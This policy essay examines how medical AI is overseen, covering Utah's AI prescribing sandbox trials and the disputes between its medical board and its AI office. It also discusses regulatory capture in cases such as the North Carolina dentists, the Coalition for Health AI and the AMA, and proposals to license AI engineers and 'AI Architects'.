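The state had meanwhile approved a second refill trial, run by Legion Health and limited to maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions. In October it announced three more trials, along with the outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI would renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor exercises for women. The third, from Nolla Health, went further than any refill trial because its AI can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription.

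ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages of Nolla's pilot. A doctor approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it may not treat severe acne, children or pregnant women. Nolla says it worked with both the AI office and the medical board before launch, which is what the board had wanted in the Doctronic case.

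The state's general rules for trials like Nolla's are also stricter than those it first gave Doctronic. Before the AI can prescribe without prior approval, doctors must have agreed with it at least 95% of the time, and it must not have missed any case it should have referred to a human. Later samples must cover at least 10% of prescriptions. In the earlier example, doubling the sample from 5% to 10% would cut the chance of seeing no serious errors from 8% to about 0.5%. Companies must report a severe harm within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing everything.

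The board had no power to stop the trial, but it had some influence through its medical credibility, its public meetings, allies who wrote letters, and the state's promise to collaborate. Another state could ignore a board in the same position.

### Powers compared

Utah's AI office and its medical board differ in ways that apply well beyond Utah. The table compares professional bodies with government regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices.

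| | Professional bodies | Government regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Some boards control licences and others only advise; associations have no such power | Can enforce rules against companies and sometimes waive them |
| Geographic reach | One state for a board, a whole country for many associations | One state for Utah's AI office, the whole country for the FDA |
| Access to model data | Whatever a licence holder has or a company volunteers | Whatever a law or contract requires |
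| Speed | Often months, because members meet only occasionally | Utah can end a trial at once; FDA reviews usually take months |
| Sanctions | Loss of a licence or membership | Loss of permission, fines or an end to sales |
| Public accountability | Boards usually meet in public; associations answer to members | Elected politicians oversee them, and the public can request records |

The legislature that gave a board its authority can also give it to another body. Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that a national coalition is preparing sandbox bills for the 2027 legislative sessions, and that proposals in Washington, D.C. would restrict state regulation of AI. Bills like the Cicero Institute's would create a separate body for medical AI. Federal antitrust law can apply to a board run by practising members, so boards must also be careful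 about excluding competitors. Boards can still act within their own powers. Washington State's medical commission, for example, is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence.

Utah's AI office gets more information than a medical board normally would, because it made reporting a condition of permission. The company has to send regular figures on every approval and refusal, whereas a board usually hears about a bad prescription only if somebody complains. The later outside check matters because the data comes from the company. The data also mostly covers results. The reporting terms let the office ask for "any other relevant information", but they do not mention the model's training data or give the office a right to test the model. A company that built its product on another developer's model might have little of that information to hand over.

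Permission in a sandbox is also easier to withdraw than a licence. A board that wants to revoke a doctor's licence must prove misconduct and give the doctor a hearing. Utah's AI office can end a trial without proving anything, and the company has no property right in its place in the trial. This is a powerful sanction, but the office may be reluctant to use it on its own flagship trial because its job includes promoting innovation. It declined to pause that trial.

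The state also launched the trial quickly, which was part of the problem. About two months passed between the signatures and the first renewals, roughly the normal gap between medical board meetings. A rule that no trial may start until the board has met and commented would have delayed Doctronic by a few weeks.

Utah's government did well on openness after the launch. The agreements and the lists of approved drugs are public, and the AI office reports to the legislature every year. But the state treats companies' applications as protected records, and the public learned about the Doctronic trial only once it was running. The board had to work in the open from the start, and the state criticised the board when it didn't. It would be fairer to hold the state and the board to the same standard before a trial begins.

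### The federation's workgroup

A state board's authority ends at the state border, while Doctronic offers video visits with doctors in all 50 states. The boards coordinate mainly through the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose 2024 policy made doctors responsible for the AI tools they use.

In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited that policy as a call for regulators and innovators to work together. A federation representative told the Utah board in June that the federation had written its guidance for AI that assists a doctor and had none for AI that works autonomously. Doctronic was therefore relying on a policy that did not cover the autonomous use it eventually wanted.

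On 19 May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup to fill this gap. The workgroup will study the new state sandboxes and AI used in patient care, especially tools that do clinical work with little or no direct supervision from a doctor. It will then write a report with recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. These could cover who must supervise the AI, what patients should know, what records companies should keep and what standard of care applies to the tool.

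In July, 11 organisations asked the federation to act more quickly by pressing state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until further review. They included Public Citizen, which published the letter, and the American Federation of Teachers. The organisations proposed that a doctor should meaningfully review each patient's circumstances, and that companies should record what the AI relied on, what it recommended and how the doctor responded. They also argued that state technology offices should defer to medical boards on medical practice.

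The proposal on records is the most useful of these, because no board can investigate a harmful renewal without records. Deference is harder to justify as a general rule, because it would give a board of practitioners the final say over a product that competes with them. Utah's board also raised good questions about refills but did not show that it could evaluate the software.

The workgroup does not appear to have published a report or guidelines yet. Any guidelines would be nonbinding on state boards, as the 2024 policy is, but they could spare each of the 50 states from writing its own definition of autonomous AI. Slides that the State of Utah published for the board list other gaps the workgroup could help with, including no standard way to report near misses and no clear line between a trial and ordinary use.

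### Medical judgement and skill in testing models

Both sides in Utah claimed expertise, but of different kinds. The board's members know medicine, so they can say which drugs need regular blood tests, which symptoms should stop a renewal and how serious a particular mistake would be. They can see why flecainide is a poor choice for a first experiment without understanding language models.

Testing a model is a different skill from reviewing its prescriptions. The tester has to design cases that resemble real patients, work out how many are needed to find rare failures, try to trick the system, and repeat the tests whenever the company changes it. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. Doctors reviewing a few hundred ordinary refills would probably have missed them, because patients don't usually try to break the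 software. The AI office judged that the safeguards kept the risk to typical users low.

Overseeing medical AI takes both medical and AI expertise. The AI office's team overseeing the trial had five AI specialists and no doctors, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, so it had to get medical judgement from outside. The board had medical expertise but lacked AI expertise. Its chair, Alan Smith, pointed out in a meeting that a patient might leave out part of their medical history, by accident or on purpose. This is a real danger for human doctors as well, but identifying it doesn't show how often it would lead the AI to make mistakes.

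In a joint test, a doctor could identify a danger and a tester could measure how often an AI system misses it. Suppose a patient takes an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, and has recently started taking potassium supplements. A doctor would know that the combination can raise potassium to a dangerous level. A tester could then write a thousand versions of the patient's conversation with the AI, in which the patient mentions the supplements clearly, vaguely or only when asked, and count how often the AI notices the danger.

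Utah has moved towards this arrangement. The AI office's advisory group includes doctors, pharmacists and researchers, along with Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor. Critics of the trial have cited her article on it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The board's working group adds people who have disciplined doctors and seen how prescribing goes wrong.

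The FDA has both kinds of expertise and stronger powers than either side in Utah. It employs doctors, statisticians and engineers. It can require evidence about a medical device before the maker sells it, inspect the maker, and act against unsafe products. But it generally leaves the practice of medicine to the states, and there is a dispute over whether prescribing software is a device or a form of practice. In *ASCO AI in Oncology*, the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system needed the FDA's permission.

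Nobody seems to be answering that question. The FDA, the agency best equipped to judge the software, has so far left the job to a small state office. Utah officials say their agreements do not affect the FDA's authority, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, notes that the FDA has in the past deferred to states that authorised a practice under their own law.

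The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has the skill to test advanced models but lacks a regulator's powers. It examines models for dangers such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Frontier developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release, so its researchers can study the model itself, which a medical board almost never can. But the British government set it up in 2023 without any legal power to demand access or block a release, so a developer that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway.

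## Capture by members and by AI companies

Capture occurs when an oversight body favours the interests of those it oversees, or of those who fund or staff it. A professional body can be captured by its own members or by AI companies. For example, a medical board could ban a safe AI product to protect doctors' fees, or a standards society could weaken a test to keep an AI company's money.

### What counts as capture

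The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation from the state, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that costs each customer a few dollars can be worth a great deal to the firms it protects. Those firms have good reason to offer politicians votes and money for it, while customers have little reason to find out about it.

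Stigler applied the same reasoning to occupations, since a licence keeps out newcomers. Industries also want the state to restrict substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine, and doctors might see AI prescribing as such a substitute.

His own evidence on licensing was weak. He looked at 11 occupations and asked whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger or more concentrated in cities. The statistically significant results all pointed the way he predicted, but more than half were not significant, and he called the results "not robust". Veterinarians, one of the 11, mainly served livestock farmers. States with more livestock licensed vets later, perhaps because farmers could organise against licensing. By that logic, doctors should find it harder to keep out AI than to keep out unlicensed healers, since their opponents now include some very rich companies.

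Later scholars set a higher standard of proof. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore say what the public interest requires, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move. Showing that the industry gained is not enough, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

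Under this definition, an accreditor can honestly agree with an AI developer without being captured. If a developer correctly points out that one of the accreditor's tests is useless, dropping the test is good policy, even though it saves the developer money.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does more good than having no rule, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the rule were removed or completely replaced. Many of Stigler's followers treated any sign of capture as a reason to deregulate. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view. A rule can improve safety and still hurt competition. If drug makers must prove that a new drug works, for example, large firms can afford the proof more easily than small ones.

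### The North Carolina dentists

The leading American case on capture by members is about teeth whitening. The facts below come from the Supreme Court's opinion, as published by FindLaw.

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people without a dental licence were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board. A few warned that customers might be harmed, but most were chiefly worried about the low prices. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers to stop, although state law did not mention whitening. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. The board also wrote to shopping malls, suggesting that they consider expelling the whitening kiosks, and the newcomers left the market.

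The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board in 2010 and found plenty of evidence that the cheaper service was safe. The board replied that it was a state agency and that federal competition law does not apply to a state's own decisions.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected that defence by six votes to three. A board controlled by practising members of the profession is immune only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. The supervisor must come from outside the market, review the substance of the board's decisions, and have the power to veto or change them. The Court worried that ethical standards can blend with private motives "in a way difficult even for market participants to discern", though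 it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

A board without immunity can still win its case, because competition law allows reasonable restrictions. According to FTC staff guidance (2015), a board can generally suspend an incompetent practitioner or sue an unlicensed one without breaking the law. A state can also avoid conflict with competition law by making the board purely advisory. But the guidance interprets both market participation and control broadly. An orthodontist who never whitens teeth still counts as a market participant, and practitioners with a minority of seats can control a board if they hold a veto.

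A board's antitrust risk therefore depends on how it acts against AI. Utah's medical board ran little risk when it asked the state to suspend AI prescribing, since it could only advise. Pennsylvania's medical board went to court over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, according to MG+M's *Curb Your AI*, and that approach is also fairly safe. It is dangerous for a board to decide for itself that a rival is breaking the law and order it out of the market, as the dentists did.

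A board's formal rules can also lead to lawsuits. In April 2015 the Texas Medical Board voted to require a face-to-face visit before a doctor could prescribe. Teladoc, a company whose doctors treated patients by telephone, sued within three weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the rule while the case continued. According to its order in *Teladoc, Inc. et al v. Texas Medical Board, et al*, Teladoc had evidence that the rule would raise prices and reduce access to care.

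In Teladoc's antitrust suit, the Texas Medical Board argued that the courts and the legislature already supervised it. The judge disagreed in December 2015, partly because the legislature could not veto or modify the board's rules (National Law Review). The court never reached a final verdict. In 2017 the legislature removed the requirement for a face-to-face meeting, and Teladoc dropped the suit (Semko, 2017, *Teladoc Antitrust Litigation Reaches the End of the Road*). Boards don't always lose these arguments, and the same board was found immune in a different case (Foley & Lardner, 2017, *Texas Medical Board Immune from Antitrust Suit Over Alternative Medicine Services*).

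A rule requiring a doctor to see every patient before AI renews a prescription would be a lot like the Texas rule. A board that wanted such a rule would be wise to collect evidence of harm first and have a state official with veto power approve it before it took effect.

Private associations don't have a state's immunity from antitrust law, and federal officials have recently taken more interest in them. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes two actions from December 2025. The FTC supported a Texas proposal to end the American Bar Association's control over which law schools' graduates are eligible for admission to the bar, and the state's supreme court adopted it in January 2026. The Justice Department told a court that the veterinary association's accreditation standards are not exempt from competition law. An accreditor that required hospitals to buy only certain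 AI products could face a similar challenge.

The Supreme Court's solution reduces the danger from self-interested practitioners by giving a state official the final decision, but that official may have interests too. In Utah, the official best placed to supervise the medical board had already signed the agreement that the board opposed.

### Prices, quality and interested warnings

Economists have studied for decades whether licensing protects the public or mostly raises prices. A 2015 White House review, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that stricter licensing was associated with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12.

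Licensing rules also vary more between states than the risks seem to. American Action Forum's *FTC Set to Examine Occupational Licensing* reports that a land surveyor needs 16,000 hours of experience in Washington State and 4,000 in Vermont. Differences in the difficulty of the work are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The study closest to the dispute over AI prescribing is about nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. In a 2016 paper, Morris Kleiner and colleagues compared states that let nurse practitioners prescribe more independently with states that reserved more of this work for doctors. They found that the stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, but found no sign of a difference in infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance. These measures could miss a modest change in the quality of care.

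Licensing has sometimes saved lives. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that American laws passed between 1900 and 1940 requiring midwives to hold a licence cut maternal deaths by roughly 6% to 7%. Many midwives of that period had little formal training, so even a basic requirement could remove some dangerous practitioners. Nurse practitioners already have graduate training and their own licence, so an extra restriction has less to improve.

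An untested medical chatbot is more like the untrained midwife, because nobody knows how often it makes serious mistakes. If it later builds a good record with real patients, the nurse practitioner study becomes the better guide, and a rule that keeps doctors in charge may mostly keep prices up. The evidence therefore supports strict entry rules for new AI products and regular reviews of whether those rules are still needed.

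The risk of capture does not justify ignoring a profession's warnings. Justice Alito, who dissented in the dental case, pointed out that a dental board made up of accountants would be less likely to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry. People with a financial interest often support the same rule as people with a sincere concern. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales.

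Practitioners dominated the boards in both North Carolina and Utah, but the boards had different evidence for their warnings. In North Carolina, dentists complained mainly about price, and the FTC found that teeth whitening was safe. Utah's board named specific medical dangers, people with no fees to protect shared its concern, and the state later removed two risky drugs from the trial. The Cicero Institute has proposed requiring a two-thirds vote to restrict medical AI, which would make both kinds of warning equally hard to act on.

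### The Coalition for Health AI and its critics

The best-known accusation of capture by AI companies is against the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which helped the Joint Commission write its guidance for hospitals. HealthLeaders names Microsoft, OpenAI, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health among its backers. Amazon was one of its four founding industry partners, according to STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025). CHAI has about 3,000 members, according to DistilINFO, so membership alone is weak evidence of a company's influence.

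CHAI wanted private "assurance laboratories" to test medical AI against voluntary standards. The Biden administration had been interested in such outside testing, but the Trump administration was hostile. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, said of CHAI, "They don't speak for us" (Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, warned that CHAI could build a "regulatory cartel" (Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*).

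O'Neill and Marty Makary, who headed the FDA, made the full case in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They argued that large technology companies and hospital systems had built CHAI while start-ups were developing rival products, and that the previous administration had let it act as a regulator. They also objected that Biden appointees had sat on CHAI's board while the health department was planning outside audits that CHAI might carry out. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* quotes O'Neill telling Politico that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work to "their competitors or people that are entangled with their competitors".

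CHAI defended its work as an effort to set standards for safety and transparency and said it wanted to work with HHS (Gamble, 2025, *CHAI Addresses Criticism Over Standards, Aims to Work With HHS Leaders*).

The officials did not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. In their article, they give no example of a start-up that CHAI kept out of the market. On motive, they say only that the founders were "perhaps looking to undercut their new competitors". CHAI also had no legal power to approve or ban a product. In their joint guidance, CHAI and the Joint Commission tell hospitals to question their vendors, which creates work for CHAI's own corporate members.

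But the officials' objection to the structure is reasonable, and close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the dentists. A start-up has good reason to worry if its rivals help design the test it must pass, even if everyone means well. Large companies can also spread the cost of testing over more customers. If hospitals began to require a laboratory's approval, even a voluntary test could shut out small firms.

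Capture could also push CHAI towards tests that are too easy. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture, as opposed to the anticompetitive capture that the officials described. CHAI's support for voluntary, anonymous reports of harm may be a sign of this, but anonymity also has a legitimate justification.

O'Neill's criticism of CHAI may be right, but it also suited his department, HHS, which wanted fewer obstacles to AI. His office leads the department's AI strategy, and HHS has asked the public how it can speed up adoption. In Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O'Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, he called for "lighter regulation".

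STAT reported at the time that CHAI was losing support and key members, but it has stayed active. In July 2026 it started a programme to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). In August it set up a group on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026). By December its chief executive, Brian Anderson, was saying that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026). That message is awkward for members that sell those tools, but it could bring more business to the laboratories.

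### Committee seats, royalties and access to data

Companies can also influence a professional body by sending people to its meetings. The clearest example is from 1980, when the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies were not immune from an antitrust claim over the vote. The case meets even Carpenter and Moss's demand for evidence of intent, because the new members joined to vote.

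Company staff usually get onto committees because they know the technology and their employers pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's opinion piece *Professional Societies* claims that company engineers also fill most seats on the American car engineers' standards committees, but gives no figures.

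A committee made up mostly of AI company employees can still write a strong standard. The companies may disagree with each other, and a committee without their employees might write requirements that nobody can test. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers, sensibly says that no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the votes on safety standards. But this safeguard depends on how the committee classifies its members, since a consultant whose main client is an AI company could count as an independent expert.

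Professional bodies also earn money from AI companies that license their material. The AMA owns the codes that American doctors use to bill for their work, and it earns far more from royalties than from membership dues. A company that builds the codes into its software generally needs a licence. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, signed a deal to use articles from the AMA's journals. It already had a deal with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which belongs to the Massachusetts Medical Society. The announcements did not give a price.

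These deals give the AMA a reason to welcome AI, while its members' fees give it a reason to resist AI that replaces doctors. The two pressures may not cancel out, because the AMA could easily favour AI that doctors use and pay for while opposing AI that patients use without a doctor, whatever the evidence on safety. Its policy so far fits that pattern, although an honest belief that doctors make AI safer would produce the same policy.

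A professional body may also depend on AI companies for data access, which is harder to see in a budget than funding. If the body can test a model only with the developer's permission, it has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict, because the developer might refuse next time. The radiologists' registry has less of this problem because hospitals supply its data.

### Four tests for capture

Outsiders can rarely observe a body's motives, but they can ask four questions that have observable answers.

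- **Who pays, and what share?** A body that gets 2% of its income from an AI company can afford to lose it, while one that gets 40% may have to dismiss staff. The share should be worked out for the unit that makes the judgement. The AI companies' pledges to the AFT's teacher academy matter much more to the academy than to the union.
- **Who votes?** A company that attends meetings has less power than one that can block a decision.
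- **Has the body ever acted against a funder?** One costly decision is better evidence than a policy on conflicts of interest.
- **Does it publish dissent?** Minority opinions let outsiders see which objections the majority overruled.

The table applies them to a licensing board, an association and an industry coalition.

| | Utah's medical board | AMA | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Doctors, through licence fees; no known AI money | Mostly customers, some of them AI companies; share unclear | Technology companies and health systems; shares unclear |
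| Who votes | 12 of 14 members are doctors or physician assistants | Delegates from the medical profession | Unclear how much weight companies have |
| Action against a funder | Can recommend discipline for doctors | Has called for federal oversight of generative AI | No publicly known case |
| Published dissent | Minutes record why two public members did not sign the letter on AI | Delegates debate proposals openly | No publicly known minority reports |

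Utah's board looks well protected from AI companies but poorly protected from its own members' interests. The AMA has the same weakness and also gets some income from AI. CHAI is the most exposed to AI companies, but a large part of the problem is that its funding and voting rules are unclear, which it could fix by publishing its income by source and its voting rules. The best evidence of its independence would be a public report from one of its laboratories that a major member's product had failed. Such a report would also help answer the usual doubt about auditors paid by their clients.

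These questions measure exposure to capture, so a poor result doesn't prove that any decision was corrupt. For example, a body may never have acted against a funder because no funder has given it cause. The third question becomes more useful as a body handles more cases.

### Pressure on state regulators

Government agencies don't depend on membership fees, but AI companies can influence them through politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. No medical association could match that sum on AI alone. Elected politicians set agencies' budgets and write the laws they enforce, so a company can weaken an agency without contacting its staff.

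Staff also move to the companies they once regulated. In a 2016 study of people who had reviewed cancer drugs for the FDA, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found that 15 of the 26 who left went on to work for or advise drug companies. The prospect of such jobs could make reviewers lenient, but the moves could also just mean that few other employers need their skills. Carpenter and Moss warn against treating such moves as proof of capture. They cite a telecommunications commissioner who took a senior job with a regulated company about a year after a series of decisions that favoured the industry. The timing makes capture plausible, but proving it would require showing that the job influenced the commissioner's votes.

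Political direction can change an agency's position much faster. In 2024 the FTC settled a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC reversed the resulting order on 22 December 2025 (Proskauer), eleven days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Olshan's *AI and Consumer Protection* quotes the agency's finding that the settlement "unduly burdens innovation in the nascent AI industry". This isn't necessarily capture, since voters can choose a government that wants less regulation. But a company under an FTC order can now hope that an election will get the order removed. A governor who wanted the same result from a state medical board might have to wait for its members' terms to end, and would still have to appoint doctors to most of the seats.

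## Licensing the people who build and audit AI

No board can discipline the engineers who train AI models, because the work requires no licence. Some scholars want governments to require one, which would create a profession inside the AI companies. Others want to professionalise the companies' outside auditors. Either profession would have technical knowledge that medical and legal boards lack, and its members would owe a duty to the public as well as to whoever pays them.

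### Sharma's plan for AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has proposed the fullest plan for licensing engineers. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) traces harmful AI to engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. One example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19, some of which went into use within four weeks. Researchers who reviewed 731 models for diagnosing patients or predicting their outcomes found only five that performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias.

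Under the plan, nobody could build commercial AI products without a licence. Candidates would first take an accredited degree with compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics, which very few AI degrees now include. A federal board would set the entry requirements and decide which jobs need a licence. Training a model would certainly require one, but Sharma leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model would too. Academic research and open-source projects would be exempt.

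The board and professional associations would also write detailed technical and ethical rules. Sharma's model for these rules is the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which thousands of experts took six years to write. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the rules, and the board could fine the engineer or suspend or revoke their licence. To keep engineers from protecting one another, Sharma suggests giving half the board's seats to people who aren't practising engineers, and perhaps leaving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

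People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they hadn't bought the product. American courts have refused to treat bad programming as malpractice, partly because programmers have no licence and no governing body. If engineers were licensed, a court would compare the engineer's work with the profession's accepted practice, which other engineers would explain. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

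Sharma told Fordham in an interview, "My goal was provocation," and added that doctors also resisted licensing until lawsuits made them want it. Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* notes that the argument over licensing software engineers is decades old. Sharma's licence would reserve some work for its holders, unlike the American software engineering licence, whose exam closed for lack of candidates.

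### Could a licence back up a refusal?

Sharma thinks a licence would help engineers refuse unsafe orders. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if the rush would amount to malpractice. In the same way, if the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one. The argument depends on five premises:

1. Engineers' decisions cause much of the harm from AI, and engineers can recognise an unsafe decision.
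2. They go ahead anyway because their employer wants the product sooner.
3. The profession can write rules precise enough to show that a particular order breaks them.
4. Engineers who could lose their licence for obeying such an order will refuse it.
5. The company cannot get the work done by someone else, in another country or by AI.

If all five are true, the company has to withdraw the order.

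Some critics reject the premise of licensing engineers, because boards and executives decide what a company builds. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, replies that these people lack the expertise to judge whether a product is feasible or how long it should take, so they depend on engineers to tell them. This answers the objection well for decisions about how to build a product, but less well for decisions about whether to build it, because a chief executive needs no technical training to order a release by Friday or approve a larger model. Engineers could then do every step competently and still produce something dangerous.

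### What counts as safe practice?

Writing precise rules is harder than Sharma suggests. Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software liability, wrote in Lawfare that experts remain sharply divided after long efforts to define reasonable software development, and that there is little evidence that any approach is obviously safer than another. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) would therefore start with strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Courts could later move to a malpractice standard for work that requires judgement and on which experts still disagree.

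Sharma has several replies. AI engineers already have some accepted methods, such as checking data for bias and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Many people who build AI products don't know even basic statistics, so a modest minimum standard would stop some of the worst work. Doctors also practice without complete knowledge, and prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work.

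The point about basic competence is convincing for the COVID tools and many small companies, but much less so for OpenAI or Google, whose engineers know their statistics. The comparison with drugs is also incomplete, because even when doctors don't know why a drug works, trials have measured whether it does and how often it harms people. Developers have no equally reliable way to test whether a new frontier model will behave safely once millions of people use it.

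Sharma's remaining reply creates a problem for the rest of the plan. A professional standard can accept several schools of thought if responsible experts support each one, so an engineer with a minority view does not commit malpractice. That protects engineers in court but weakens their power to refuse. Suppose an engineer thinks a model needs another month of tests for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, while a colleague from another accepted school considers the existing tests sufficient. Neither is breaking a rule, so the company can give the job to the colleague.

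As with ordinary software, the profession could still punish engineers who skip tests or hide the results. It could also forbid them to release a model before an outside team has reported on it. Licensing could help an engineer who refused to break such rules, but it could do little for one who simply thought the model too dangerous.

Sharma wants engineers independent of corporate interests to write the rules, but reports that in 2021 more than twice as many new AI PhDs went to industry as to universities. Many of the people best qualified to write rules for frontier developers work for those developers. Filling half the board with outsiders would reduce these employees' influence, but the outsiders would have to rely on them for technical advice.

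### Twenty engineers or one signature

Even a clear rule may fail if many people can do the work. Suppose any one of 20 engineers at a company could carry out an order, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 refuse is only about 12% (0.9^20). If each has a 99% chance of refusing, it rises to about 82%. A licence would therefore have to make almost every engineer refuse, which depends more on precise rules than on the courage of a few engineers.

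Large teams also make it hard to decide whom to punish. Sharma draws a rule from the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected the defence that each engineer was responsible only for part of the work, and held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for the whole structure. Sharma would make whoever approves an AI product similarly responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the red-teaming.

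A single signature makes it clear whom to blame, but it would certify less about a frontier model than about the Hyatt walkway. An engineer could have calculated the load on the walkway's supports and seen that they were too weak. Nobody can check a frontier model that way, so the signer could honestly certify only that the company ran certain tests and got certain results. An investigator would still know whom to question first, but the company might be tempted to choose a junior employee to sign.

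NiFhaolain and colleagues propose licensing only the people who sign off on certain AI systems, whom they call "AI Architects", and leaving other developers unregulated. An architect would consider human rights at the planning stage, check that data policies were working, review which features of the data the model used and certify the model before release. They would also explain the system's decisions to the people affected. Architects would be personally liable for their mistakes and carry insurance against them.

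The architect's professional duties would take precedence over duties to the employer, as they do for a solicitor who works inside a company. NiFhaolain and colleagues contrast the architect with the "ethical leads" some companies employ, because a company can ignore its own ethics guidelines or make the lead redundant. Dismissing an architect for doing the job properly could count as wrongful dismissal.

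A statute would have to spell out that protection, because a court can refuse to infer it from a professional's duty to report danger. Roger Balla was a company lawyer at Gambro, which sold kidney dialysis equipment in the United States. In 1985 he told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of dialysis filters that did not meet federal rules. Gambro fired him. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let him sue for retaliation, partly because the lawyers' conduct rules already obliged him to report the danger. Courts in some other states have treated lawyers in his position more favourably.

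Even if the law protects an architect who refuses to sign, the company might quietly give the next project to someone else. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the company to report every refusal, so that a second architect could not approve the same model without explaining why the first was wrong.

The proposal has two practical strengths. Governments could start by requiring an architect for the AI systems they buy, which would create demand for the profession before any general law. NiFhaolain and colleagues also suggest comparing projects with and without an architect to see whether architects reduce human rights violations. As with certified hospitals, a fair comparison would need similar projects in both groups.

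### Work done abroad or by AI

A company that dislikes American licensing could move its engineers to London or Toronto. Sharma proposes a federal licence because AI crosses borders easily, but a federal licence would only stop companies from choosing the most lenient state. To cover work done abroad, the law would have to apply based on where a company sells its product. For example, it could ban the sale of an AI system in the United States unless a licensed engineer had approved the system.

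Financial auditing shows that a country can use access to its market to enforce oversight of foreign firms. A foreign firm that audits a company listed on an American stock exchange must register with the American board that oversees auditors. China blocked the board's inspectors for years. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, and the inspectors gained access in 2022. China valued access to a large market more than keeping the inspectors out. A threat to cut off market access would mean little to an AI developer that did not sell in the United States or that kept its best model for its own use.

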